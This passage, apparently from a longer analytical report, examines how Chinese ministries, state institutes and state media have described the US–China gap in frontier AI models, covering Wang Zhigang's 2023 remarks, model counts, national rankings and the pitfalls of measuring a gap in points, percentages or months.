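# How Chinese officials and state media have judged the US–China gap in frontier AI, before and after DeepSeek

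## Who assesses AI progress for the Chinese state, and what a "gap" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write text and code. The US company OpenAI brought the technology to a wide public when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, whose government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier. In that plan, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a new focus of international competition. Since ChatGPT's launch, Chinese ministers, state research institutes and state newspapers have repeatedly judged how far the country's best models trail the best American ones.

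Their comparisons concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The capability gap is the difference between the best US and the best Chinese models, whether expressed in test points, per cent, months or words. Because US models improve too, Chinese models can improve a great deal without the gap narrowing.

### Who speaks, and for whom

Statements about the gap come from bodies of very unequal standing. The Communist Party stands above the government, and its leaders outrank every ministry.

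| Speaker | Who controls it | Usual audience | Weight of its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders: Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body | The Party itself | Officials, then the whole country | Highest; they set the line for everyone below |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST); Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | State Council | Officials, companies, the press | A minister speaks for the ministry |
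| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT | The ministry and industry | Expert work, often close to the ministry's view |
| CCID, a second research institute, with a trade newspaper, *China Electronics News* | MIIT | Government departments and industry | Expert advice |
| *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal | Central Committee of the Party | Party officials | Depends largely on who signs the article |
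| *People's Daily* | Central Committee | Party members and the public | Editorials and "commentator" articles speak for the Central Committee; signed articles do not |
| Xinhua, the state news agency | State Council | Other media, readers at home and abroad | High when it releases an official text, otherwise that of a news report |
| *Global Times* | *People's Daily* | A mass readership, also in English | Low as a guide to policy |
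| *China Daily* | The Party's Central Publicity Department | Foreign readers | Low as a guide to policy |

Leaders seldom use measurements when they judge China's progress. Xi (2024), in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, reviewed the country's recent scientific successes and then warned of weaknesses in original innovation and talent. Lower officials have to start from such judgements, even though they don't specify the size of any gap. The wording deserves attention because officials vet a leader's remarks before state media publish them. Remarks reported only by a foreign newspaper have not been vetted in this way.

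The ministries assess progress that they are responsible for. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *2022 Nationwide S&T Work Conference Convened in Beijing* (2022) describes the meeting where the ministry reviewed the past year's progress and set priorities for the next. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes policy for the industries that build and use AI. Digital Watch's *China sets AI integration targets for communications networks* reports on one such policy, a three-year plan with targets for 2028.

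Of the two institutes under MIIT, CAICT has the wider role. According to *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile by DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, CAICT works on technical standards, certifies equipment in 5G trials and takes part in cybersecurity reviews. Its senior staff also write articles that give MIIT's view of an industry, and DigiChina reads its white papers partly as the ministry's attempt to gain influence against rival agencies. The role has grown since then. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) describes preparations for a CAICT centre that would review AI projects and advise companies. CAICT tests Chinese models and answers to a ministry that wants them to succeed, so its measurements come from an interested party. They can still be sound, and they are better evidence than a newspaper's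 description. The same caution applies to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests both Chinese and US models.

CCID writes partly for officials. Its digest of 28 July 2025 was a Chinese edition of a study by Harvard's Belfer Center, *2025年关键与新兴技术指数报告* (2025), which ranks 25 countries by their strength in AI, chips, biotechnology, space and quantum technology. In an opening note, CCID's staff said they hoped the digest would help "relevant departments" of the Chinese government. CCID chose the study but did not produce the ranking.

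The general public mostly sees the institutes' figures through Xinhua. *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (Xinhua, 2025) relayed a CAICT estimate of the industry's size, about $170 billion. Xinhua did not check the estimate independently, and an industry's size does not measure how good its models are.

No Chinese state outlet is independent. State Media Monitor's *China* surveys the ownership and management of 17 active media organisations and finds that none has an independent board, a charter of editorial autonomy or outside oversight. The outlets differ in role and tone. Xinhua's official job is to release authoritative Party and government news. China Media Project (2026) places Xinhua and *China Daily* in the apparatus that the leadership strengthened from the late 2000s to influence opinion abroad. According to Lingua Sinica's *PRC Media Outlet*, *Global Times*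 is more nationalistic than most Party media and sometimes seems to have more latitude. Its boasts are therefore poor evidence of what a ministry believes.

Repetition also proves little, because ten newspapers that print the same sentence about AI may amount to one source. Stanford SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice* summarises research on more than 11 million articles published between 2012 and 2022 in 46 local Party and commercial newspapers. The researchers used leaked propaganda directives to help trace articles that the authorities had ordered many newspapers to run.

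Readers abroad are most likely to misjudge signed opinion pieces. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), published in *China Daily*, is typical. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in it that recent Chinese models had strengthened a spreading perception of China as a leading AI power in its own right, where people had once seen it as chasing the United States. A note below the article says that the views do not necessarily reflect those of *China Daily*. An earlier *China Daily* opinion piece about the Chinese company DeepSeek, by a commentator based in Hong Kong, carried the same disclaimer. It would be wrong to report Xiao's statement as a finding of the Chinese government, because it is an academic's description of a perception and no ministry or institute stands behind it. The article does show what the editors of a state newspaper were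 willing to publish for foreign readers.

News reports also quote other people's judgments. China Daily (2026) cited "industry experts" as saying that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had set Chinese AI on a faster path to maturity. *Chinese AI Wows the World with Continuous Innovation* (Gong, 2026), published in MOST's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, quoted the US news site Axios: "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." That judgment has whatever authority Axios has, and its appearance in a ministry's newspaper does not make it the ministry's own assessment.

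### Models and tests

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Chinese sources usually call these models "open source", which overstates how open most of them are. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a paper from MERICS, a German institute for the study of China, notes that developers generally keep the training code and data to themselves, so others can build on a model but cannot recreate it. Claims about the gap also depend on whether they cover only open-weight models, because the leading US companies keep their strongest models closed and a country can therefore lead in open-weight models while trailing at the frontier.

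A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Once the best models all score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them, a state known as saturation. Even before that point, the choice of benchmark can decide the result. The scores that Meinhardt and colleagues collected in December 2025 include those of two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They scored 83.5 and 83.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of language understanding, but 56 and 47 on an index that combines ten evaluations.

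Developers also publish their own results, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that CAISI found many leading models performed differently under independent testing. Companies can also tune their models to climb popular leaderboards. CAICT has its own benchmark system, Fangsheng, so Chinese officials do not depend on foreign tests.

### Following, running alongside, leading

Official Chinese texts often grade a technology by whether China is following (跟跑), running alongside (并跑) or leading (领跑), rather than by a score. The State Council's *国务院关于印发“十三五”国家科技创新规划的通知* (2016), the cabinet's science plan for 2016 to 2020, declared that Chinese science had moved from mainly following to a new stage in which all three coexisted. Two years later the science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters that cases of running alongside and leading were increasingly common and that China was moving faster towards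 the "first phalanx" of nations, according to an account posted by CATAS, a state academy for tropical agriculture. Wan backed the claim with national totals, including second place in the world for scientific papers and first for patent applications, but these figures don't measure how far China is behind the leading country.

The stages have also served as a plan for AI. A call for research proposals under the state's AI programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, sets out a two-step strategy of first running alongside and then leading.

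The vocabulary shows direction well but distance hardly at all, since a country that is "following" may be slightly behind or far behind. Almost any large country can safely say that all three stages exist together, because it will lead in something. A related phrase, "first tier" (第一梯队), names the group of leading countries without ranking them, so even in a group of two, the second can be far behind the first. Official writers can therefore report progress every year without committing themselves to a number that someone could check. Scholars use similar language. *世界科技发展中的中国* (Pan and Liu, 2025), an article on science strategy, placed DeepSeek among the world's top models for how efficiently it runs. A reader can easily mistake this claim about efficiency and membership of a group for one about capability.

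Chinese officials have given more exact assessments when they wanted to. A Japanese survey article, *中国における技術予測* (2006), describes a forecasting exercise in which MOST questioned experts in repeated rounds until their answers converged. The experts put China five years behind the leading country in most technologies and level with it in a few, including China's own standard for third-generation mobile phones. "Five years" is more informative than "following" because it can turn out to be wrong.

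### The units of a gap

Test points are the most direct unit, but they are meaningful only for a particular test. A percentage looks more general, but it doesn't show which tasks make up the difference. Science and Technology Daily's *China's Open AI Models Reshape Global AI Landscape* (2026) puts Kimi K3 at "95 percent" of the performance of Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. The missing 5 per cent could be easy tasks or the only ones that matter to a user. A percentage is even harder to interpret when the score is a rating with no natural zero, as on leaderboards based on users' votes.

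A lag in months is the time since a US model first reached the level that the best Chinese model has now. Journalists like this measure because it is clear. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), for example, describes China's lag as shrinking from as much as five years to a few months. The figure still depends on which test defines the level.

Counts of models measure how many capable developers a country has. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 open-weight releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in December 2025. Closed models from three US companies still scored slightly higher than the best Chinese ones, but by so little that the leaderboard listed them as tied.

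Downloads measure use and are weak evidence of capability. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and US developers for 15.8 per cent. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that users took to DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, though not the best at everything. State outlets nonetheless conflate use with capability. On a page in its *Qiushi* section, for example, China Daily (2026) followed a mention of Kimi K3's "near-frontier performance" with the cumulative downloads of Chinese open models.

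Compute (the computing power available to train and run models) and investment are inputs, and gaps in them can differ sharply from gaps in outputs. MERICS judged that Chinese AI chips did not yet match those of the US designer Nvidia, but that Chinese models were catching up. The Science and Technology Daily article that gave the 95 per cent figure, which implies near-parity, also put the expected data-centre investment of China's technology giants in 2026 at less than a tenth of what US firms spend. Both figures appear in the same paragraph, and both may be correct.

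An invented pair of countries, Arden and Belmar, makes the effect easier to see. All the figures below describe the same day.

| Unit | Arden | Belmar | The gap in a headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older test, tasks solved out of 100 | 96 | 94 | Belmar at 98 per cent of Arden's level |
| Newer, harder test, tasks solved out of 100 | 40 | 24 | Belmar at 60 per cent of Arden's level |
| Date of first reaching 24 on the harder test | Ten months ago | Today | Belmar ten months behind |
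| Models in the world's top 20 | 7 | 11 | Belmar ahead |
| Share of open-weight downloads | 30% | 45% | Belmar ahead |
| Compute, in arbitrary units | 10 | 1 | Belmar behind by a factor of ten |
| Yearly investment | $100 billion | $12 billion | Belmar spends about an eighth as much |

A minister in Belmar could cite the first row to announce parity, or the sixth to ask for more money, without saying anything false.

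Saturation can also make the gap seem to close over time when one side is still just as far behind. Suppose that ten months ago Arden's best model solved 94 tasks on the older test and Belmar's solved 70. Today Arden's solves 96 and Belmar's solves 94. Belmar is ten months behind on this test, since it has only now reached Arden's earlier score, and it is also ten months behind on the harder test. The gap on the older test shrank from 24 points to 2 because Arden had almost no room left to improve.

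### Reference dates

- **November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **26 December 2024:** DeepSeek (2024) announces DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion at a time.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek (2025) releases its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 under a permissive licence and describes its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1".
- **24 April 2026:** DeepSeek (2026) releases a preview of DeepSeek-V4 in two versions, Pro and Flash.
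- **16 July 2026 (17 July in China):** Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company states that the model still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall. It publishes the weights on 27 July, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

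## The science minister's answer on ChatGPT, March 2023

On 5 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, the minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, took questions at the "ministers' corridor" (部长通道), a press event at the yearly session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023), published in the ministry's own newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, covers his remarks on basic research, the role of companies in innovation, and ChatGPT. The newspaper paraphrased the ChatGPT question as how to view the "ChatGPT phenomenon". Wang's answer included a comparison with China, which was not part of the question as paraphrased.

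### A lag without a number

Wang began by saying that ChatGPT came out of natural language processing and natural language understanding, fields that try to make computers work with ordinary human language and that researchers had studied for many years. He said it had attracted attention because it combined large amounts of data, great computing power and strong algorithms in one model. *Sci-tech minister* (2023), from CGTN, the international arm of state television, gives the fullest English account of what followed. Wang said that everyone can make engines but the quality differs, and that football is all dribbling and shooting, "but it is not easy to be as good as Messi."

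The football comparison implies that OpenAI and its Chinese rivals worked from the same principles, and that China lagged in execution rather than for lack of some secret piece of science. That makes the gap sound like one that hard work can close, although very few footballers have reached Messi's level by training harder.

State television's video service, CCTV+, published translated extracts of Wang's answer in *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023). In them, he said the hard part was getting real-time performance and good quality from the algorithm "at the same time". A machine could understand people and hold a conversation by calculating slowly, he said, but doing so without a delay was not easy. In Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023), Wang added that OpenAI "has its advantages in this regard."

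A larger model does tend to give better answers but needs more computation for every word. But speed was probably not the main thing Chinese developers lacked. For *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say*, Liu Xiaojie (2023) asked researchers and executives about the lag that May, and they talked about investment, training data and the models' knowledge and ability to learn. One founder said even computing power was not an obstacle, because Chinese firms could rent idle capacity from foreign cloud providers at night.

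Wang said little about China's own work in language processing. He said the country had made many plans, done research for years and obtained "certain results", in CCTV+'s translation. The concrete achievements he listed were eight principles for governing AI and demonstration projects such as "smart docks". He named no Chinese language model in any of these accounts. There was no obvious Chinese model to compare with ChatGPT on benchmarks at the time, because Baidu, the first Chinese technology company to launch a rival, did so later that month.

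Wang then made a concession, which Science and Technology Daily reported in Chinese as 但目前达到像OpenAI的效果还要拭目以待, or roughly "but whether we can achieve results like OpenAI's remains to be seen". The idiom 拭目以待 literally means to wipe one's eyes and wait. CCTV+ translated the remark as "it may still take some time to reach the level of OpenAI", while Global Times had "a lot of work to be done". "Some time" suggests that China will get there, "a lot of work" makes it depend on effort, and the idiom leaves the outcome open. Science and Technology Daily used indirect speech, so the idiom could be the reporter's own. But South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023) put "wait and see" in quotation marks, which makes it likely that Wang used it. He may also have said more than one of these things.

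In every version that includes the remark, a serving minister admitted in public that China had not reached OpenAI's level. He gave no test or date, named no Chinese model, and did not place China on the official scale of following, running alongside and leading. His words would fit a lag of either six months or five years, so later events could not prove him wrong. The level he was comparing China with also rose almost at once, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March.

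Wang's remark carries more weight as an official statement than any of the figures businesspeople offered that year, but it adds little to what ChatGPT users already knew about the models. That may be why he could speak frankly.

### What each outlet kept

The articles differ, as do their headlines. *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI* (Zhang, 2023), the *China Daily* report, differs most from the others.

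| Outlet | Subject of the headline | Difficulty of answering well in real time | China's distance from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Daily | Basic research, and Messi as an explanation of ChatGPT | Left out | "Remains to be seen" (拭目以待) |
| CCTV+ | Wider use of AI for development | Kept | "may still take some time" |
| CGTN | AI for social and economic development | Kept | "may still need some time to catch up" |
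| Global Times | China's planning and research, but "more work needed" | Kept | "a lot of work to be done" |
| *China Daily* (Zhang) | Responsible use of AI | Left out | Left out |
| South China Morning Post | ChatGPT-like AI as "difficult to achieve" | Kept | "wait and see" |

*China Daily* also left out Messi. It told foreign readers that China had spent years researching natural language processing, "the technology that made ChatGPT possible". Wang had gone on to admit that China still trailed OpenAI, but the paper omitted this and moved on to ethics.

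*Minister calls for ethical AI development* (Zhang, 2023), an earlier version that went online on the afternoon of 5 March, already omitted the concession that China lagged. By the next morning, the newspaper had removed a boast that China was the first country to propose such governance principles, but it had not added the concession. A bilingual edition published on 7 March, *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI* (China Daily, 2023), also omitted it.

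CGTN and *Global Times* reported the minister's acknowledgement of the lag in English on the same day, and the ministry's newspaper reported it to Chinese readers. A provincial science department reposted the newspaper's article on 8 March. *China Daily*'s version therefore looks like one newsroom's choice of angle rather than a state effort to hide the lag from foreigners. The choice still matters for anyone who relies on a single state outlet, since the same five minutes of speech could be reported as a concession or as a call for ethics.

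Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* exaggerated the remark in the opposite direction. Its headline applied the words "very difficult to achieve" to ChatGPT-like AI as a whole, but in the article they describe ChatGPT's ability to deliver results in real time. The article also said that Chinese companies would have to overcome censorship and restrictions on chips. Those obstacles are important, but Wang does not mention them in any of the state outlets' reports.

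### The ministry in February and June

Nine days before Wang's answer, his ministry had sounded more confident. At a press conference on 24 February, a Reuters journalist asked about ChatGPT, and Chen Jiachang, head of the ministry's high-technology department, replied first. He said ChatGPT showed that large language models had acquired some features of general AI, meaning AI not confined to one kind of task. He also said that two Chinese systems, the Chinese Multimodal Pretrainer and the OPT-Omni-Perception Pretrainer, had met international standards. *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, an article in the newsletter Pekingnology, translates the exchange.

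CGTN (2023) rendered this as a statement that Chinese institutions and companies had developed "ChatGPT-like technologies that have reached an internationally advanced level". Chen's examples hardly support that description. They were multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and in the translation Chen did not claim that either could hold a conversation as ChatGPT did. He also did not cite a test. Like "first tier", "internationally advanced" does not specify who is ahead. Chen and Wang could therefore both have been right, but Wang's answer is more informative about the gap because he compared China with a named company.

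Wang also spoke in February, mostly about ethics. In *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance*, Stephen Chen quoted him calling ChatGPT "very hot indeed" and noted that he gave no details of the ethical measures he mentioned. According to Taipei Times (2023), Wang also warned against limiting such technologies too much.

By summer Chinese companies had products comparable to OpenAI's in kind, but vice minister Wu Zhaohui did not compare them when he spoke at an AI conference in Beijing on 9 June, at least in *National Business Daily*'s account. *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives that account in Chinese and English side by side. Wu said that ChatGPT had hastened the era of general AI and was leading a new industrial revolution. He said it would change how people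 divided work with machines, disrupt search and advertising, and alter the global economic landscape. He also said that countries or firms with advantages in computing power, algorithms and data might gain the capacity for future development, but he did not say who had those advantages.

In the Chinese report, Wu comes close to ranking the models when he credits ChatGPT with the "highest" (最高) ability to understand a user's intentions and to reason. The English translation uses the weaker word "excellent". Taken literally, the Chinese wording puts ChatGPT above every Chinese model. Zhao Zhiyun, head of the ministry's information institute, was more direct. Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* reports that she said China had to narrow the gap with the United States. Like Wu, she did not say how large the gap was.

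### Who put a number on it

The figures in years came from businesspeople, and mostly from one man. Zhou Hongyi founded 360 Security Technology, a Beijing antivirus company that was building its own chatbot. He also belonged to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's top advisory body, and had submitted a proposal to it that March urging China to catch up in large models. His estimates changed over the year:

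- **25 March:** Zhou told a forum organised by a State Council research centre that China was only two to three years behind GPT-4, as the trade site China Banking News (2023) reported.
- **30 March:** He cut the figure to two years. Liu Yukun (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, reported it in *China Daily*.
- **13 June:** At the launch of a new version of his chatbot, he declared Chinese models "on a par with GPT-3.5", the model behind the original ChatGPT. Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, recalled that the chatbot had given many wrong answers on stage in March.
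- **November:** He put the gap between Chinese firms and OpenAI at "one to one and half years", according to Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023).

Zhou was making a case for something each time he gave an estimate. On 30 March he was responding to an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. He argued that it was too early for China to worry about the risks because it was two years behind. In June he was selling a product. In November he wanted to show that China could win in applications even though OpenAI led in the underlying technology. None of the reports describes a test behind any of the figures. The November headline credited "industry insiders", but the article attributes the estimate only to Zhou.

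The apparent progress between March and November may also reflect only the passing of time. Someone who expects to reach a fixed target in two years will have about a year and a half left after seven months, even if nothing has gone better than planned. Zhou's November figure is roughly his March figure minus the time that had passed. The two figures are even harder to compare because he spoke of GPT-4 in March and of OpenAI in general in November.

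"Two years behind" could also mean either a forecast of the time needed to catch up or a lag counted back from the present. Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) reported Zhou's forecast that Chinese companies should take about two years to reach GPT-4's level. GPT-4 had been out for only two weeks when he spoke, so a lag counted back to its release could not yet have been two years. In June, Zhou claimed that Chinese models matched GPT-3.5, which would imply a lag of less than seven months, counted from ChatGPT's launch. Zhou's statements can therefore support a gap of half a year or of several years.

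In Liu Xiaojie's article for Yicai, a financial news outlet in Shanghai, Qiu Xipeng, who led Fudan University's model MOSS, said Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT for chatting but worse as tools for work, and would take months to catch up. Yang Zhiming, founder of the AI company iDeepWise, put them one to two generations behind and objected to measuring the gap in time, because OpenAI would keep developing faster. Researchers at Tsinghua University also described the gap in generations among themselves. In *ChatGLM*, a slide presentation about the university's own model, Dong (2023) wrote that GPT-4 showed a generational gap (代差) in their research. This is one of the year's more credible admissions, because Dong was not promoting a product launch in that sentence.

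The label "first tier" was also disputed. *China's AI R&D to Catch Up With Chat-GPT-3 in Time* (Du, 2023) reported that the venture capitalist Duane Kuang thought China had not entered it, though he considered catching up with GPT-3.5 only a matter of time. By December, Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua who also worked for the Boston Consulting Group, was telling a *Global Times* conference that the top Chinese models had reached GPT-3.5. In *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (Global Times, 2023), he acknowledged that the US led the world in AI but did not estimate the gap in months. The newspaper gave a count of Chinese models instead.

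Zhou's forecasts, unlike Wang's remark, can be checked. The range he gave in late March 2023 implied that China would match GPT-4 between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. By January 2025 DeepSeek was claiming to match o1, a later and stronger OpenAI model. If that claim was even roughly right, China reached GPT-4's level sooner than Zhou had forecast. But OpenAI had released better models by then, as Yang had warned, so matching GPT-4 did not close the gap.

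## Model counts and national rankings, 2023–2024

Less than three months after Wang Zhigang compared OpenAI to Messi, his ministry's information institute published a count of China's models, which did not measure their quality. State institutes kept publishing such counts, along with national AI rankings, until DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. Admissions of a technology gap were mostly deep inside longer reports.

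### Counting models

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) presented a map of the country's large models at a technology forum in Beijing in late May 2023. It had found 79 models with at least one billion parameters. A bilingual report by *China Daily*'s website, *【双语财讯】中国人工智能大模型呈现蓬勃发展态势* (2023), said the statistics were incomplete. Cheng Yu reported in *China Daily* that Beijing had 38 of the models and Guangdong 20, and that half of the total were open source. The United States and China together accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's large models.

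A French website broke down ISTIC's figures by year, and the *Global Times* website published a Chinese translation, Tazrout's *法媒:人工智能大模型,中国3年发布79个* (2023). The United States released 11 models in 2020 and China released 2. Each released 30 in 2021, and the United States led by 37 to 28 in 2022. China led in the first five months of 2023 with 19.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in those same five months. ISTIC's count gave it the same weight as a Chinese model with one billion parameters. The threshold for inclusion was low even by the standards of 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

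CCID, the research institute under the industry ministry, published its own count that October. In *人工智能大模型国内外最新进展、趋势研判及有关建议*, a study meant to support government decisions, Zhong Xinlong and colleagues (2023) found 130 Chinese models and 138 foreign ones by the end of July. They stated no minimum model size. "Foreign" covered every country except China, so the nearly equal totals compare China with the rest of the world, not with the United States alone.

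Their figures for new releases favour China even more. Chinese developers launched 64 models in the first seven months of 2023. The foreign total of 138 included 100 models from 2020 to 2022, which leaves at most 38 for the same seven months. On this count, China released more models than the rest of the world in the months when GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 came out. This is partly because 40 per cent of the Chinese models were built for a particular industry, such as finance or medicine, and not to rival GPT-4.

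The most widely repeated figure came from CAICT's white paper on the global digital economy, published on 2 July 2024. CAICT counted 1,328 large models worldwide and put China's share at 36 per cent, or about 478 models. China Daily (2024) opened its report by saying that China now had more than a third of the world's large language models, and added that only the US had a larger share. State media also reported less flattering figures. According to 中国日报网's *【双语财讯】报告:中国人工智能大模型数量全球占比36%* (2024), the United States had 34 per cent of the world's nearly 30,000 AI companies and China had 15 per cent.

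CCID put China's share of the world's models at 49 per cent, and less than a year later CAICT put it at 36 per cent. The share almost certainly did not fall that far. More likely, the two institutes had different rules about what to include.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses a stricter rule, counting only models that its compilers consider notable. AsianFin, a business news service, reported its count for 2023 as 61 American models and 15 Chinese. CCID had found more than four times as many Chinese models in seven months of that year. For 2024, Stanford's figures were 40 and 15, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025).

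| Count | Period | What it included | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTIC | 2020 to May 2023 | Models with at least one billion parameters | 79 | US: 78 by the end of 2022, plus fewer than 19 in 2023 |
| CCID | Up to July 2023 | Large models, no minimum size stated | 130 | All other countries: 138 |
| CAICT | Up to 2024 | Large models | About 478 | World: 1,328, with the US first |
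| Stanford | 2023 only | Models judged notable | 15 | US: 61 |

### What a share of models says about the frontier

Suppose that Belmar, the weaker of the two invented countries used earlier, has 360 of the world's 1,000 models but none of the ten strongest, so its best model ranks eleventh at best. The count does not show whether that model trails the leader by one test point or thirty, or by one month or two years. If Belmar's companies release another 360 small models next year and nobody else releases any, its share will rise to 53 per cent, but its best model will still rank no higher than eleventh.

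The count is informative only alongside a list of the strongest models. If Belmar's models were as likely to be strong as anyone else's, it should have three or four of the top ten, and the chance of having none would be about 1 per cent (0.64 to the tenth power). Since it has none, its models very probably differ from the others in some systematic way. Most of them might be small, specialised, or close copies of one another. But the count alone doesn't reveal this difference, and it adds little for someone who already has the top-ten list.

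A high model count can even be a bad sign, because it can mean that resources are split among too many developers. Zhong and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at $12 million. A hundred companies that each spent that much could produce a hundred models of roughly GPT-3's class, which would have been at the frontier in 2020. One company with the same $1.2 billion could attempt a training run a hundred times as expensive. A country with a limited supply of chips faces a similar choice, and spreading them across many companies can raise its model count while leaving fewer for any single training run.

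Judging by CAICT's figures, China seems to have spread its effort more than the United States. It had 15 per cent of the companies and 36 per cent of the models, so its share of models was 2.4 times its share of companies. The US ratio could not have exceeded 1.9, even if every non-Chinese model had been American. Chinese companies were producing more models each, on average, which might reflect greater energy or duplicated work.

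CCID tended to see the large number of Chinese models as duplication. Zhong and colleagues wanted to keep companies from crowding into low-level, similar general-purpose models. They described Chinese model development as scattered and many of the firms involved as financially weak, and predicted that competition would eliminate most models. They also noted that Chinese start-ups commonly built products by calling a foreign model over the internet or fine-tuning GPT (training it further on their own data). Some of the apparently Chinese activity therefore depended on American models.

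Other officials welcomed the large number of models. *国家信息化发展报告（2023年）* (2024), an official report on China's digital development, listed among the year's achievements that large models had gone from a "hundred-model war" (百模大战) in research to a hundred flowers blooming in applications.

### Why the institutes kept counting

A small team can count models from company announcements, without running any of them or having access to the American ones. Anyone can check the total, at least in principle. A cumulative total also never falls, because it still includes models that have gone out of use.

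A count also suits a ministry in charge of industrial policy because it can be broken down by province and industry. ISTIC could show that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang had the most models and had bought the most AI servers over three years. CCID found that major provinces and cities had issued 19 AI policies in the first half of 2023, up from 5 a year earlier. Local officials who had just subsidised computing power could point to the number of models launched in their city as a return on the money. A count is a reasonable tool for questions such as where the companies are and what they work on.

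The model count also put China in a comfortable second place, behind the United States and far ahead of everyone else. But it was misleading when newspapers presented it as evidence about the race with OpenAI, as *Global Times* did in its December 2023 article on GPT-4. Sora, the video generator that OpenAI previewed in February 2024, would have counted as one more American model, whether or not any Chinese company could match it.

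### Scoring whole countries

ISTIC also publishes a Global AI Innovation Index with Peking University. In the 2023 edition, released in July 2024, the United States scored 74.7, China 52.7 and Britain 37.9 (Liu 2024, *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year*). The index covers 46 countries and combines measures such as basic support, resources, the environment for innovation and international cooperation.

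The 22-point gap is between the countries' overall scores, not between their best models. Universities, investment and published research all raise a country's score, so a country could gain several points without training a better model. The ranking has also responded little to events at the frontier. China Daily's *World's top 10 countries in AI innovation* reported that China had climbed from third place to second in an earlier edition. The 2023 edition was the fourth in a row to place China second, so the climb dates from the 2020 edition. China's rank did not change after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

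Alongside the index, ISTIC reported that the gap with the United States in high-level talent was narrowing, because Chinese experts were publishing more at leading conferences and launching more influential open-source projects. Zhao Zhiyun, who heads the institute, said China should improve in original innovation and the use of data.

In the following edition, which covers 2024, China rose to 58.01 and the United States to 77.97. The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows* reported that the gap had shrunk from 22.02 points to 19.96. Stanford's researchers, who have their own national ranking, had found the opposite trend. In Stanford HAI's *US Ahead In AI Innovation, Easily Surpassing China In Stanford's New Ranking*, Ray Perrault, who helps direct the university's AI Index, explained why the gap was widening. ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China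 in Stanford's new ranking* described the ranking's measures, which ranged from research and investment to how responsibly a country develops the technology.

Neither of the two rankings is good evidence about frontier models. They appeared in different years, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they also combine different indicators, and whoever chooses the indicators and their weights can influence whether the measured gap grows or shrinks.

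### Where the reports admitted a gap

The tone changes most strikingly in a series of industry reports from Nankai University in Tianjin, which houses an institute for China's AI strategy. In *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告*, Liu Gang and colleagues (2022) studied 2,200 Chinese AI companies with data up to 2021 and declared that China was "leading the world" in developing the AI industry. They mapped the companies' partnerships, found that links with foreign technology suppliers were growing more slowly than domestic ones, and concluded that China's dependence on foreign core technology was gradually weakening.

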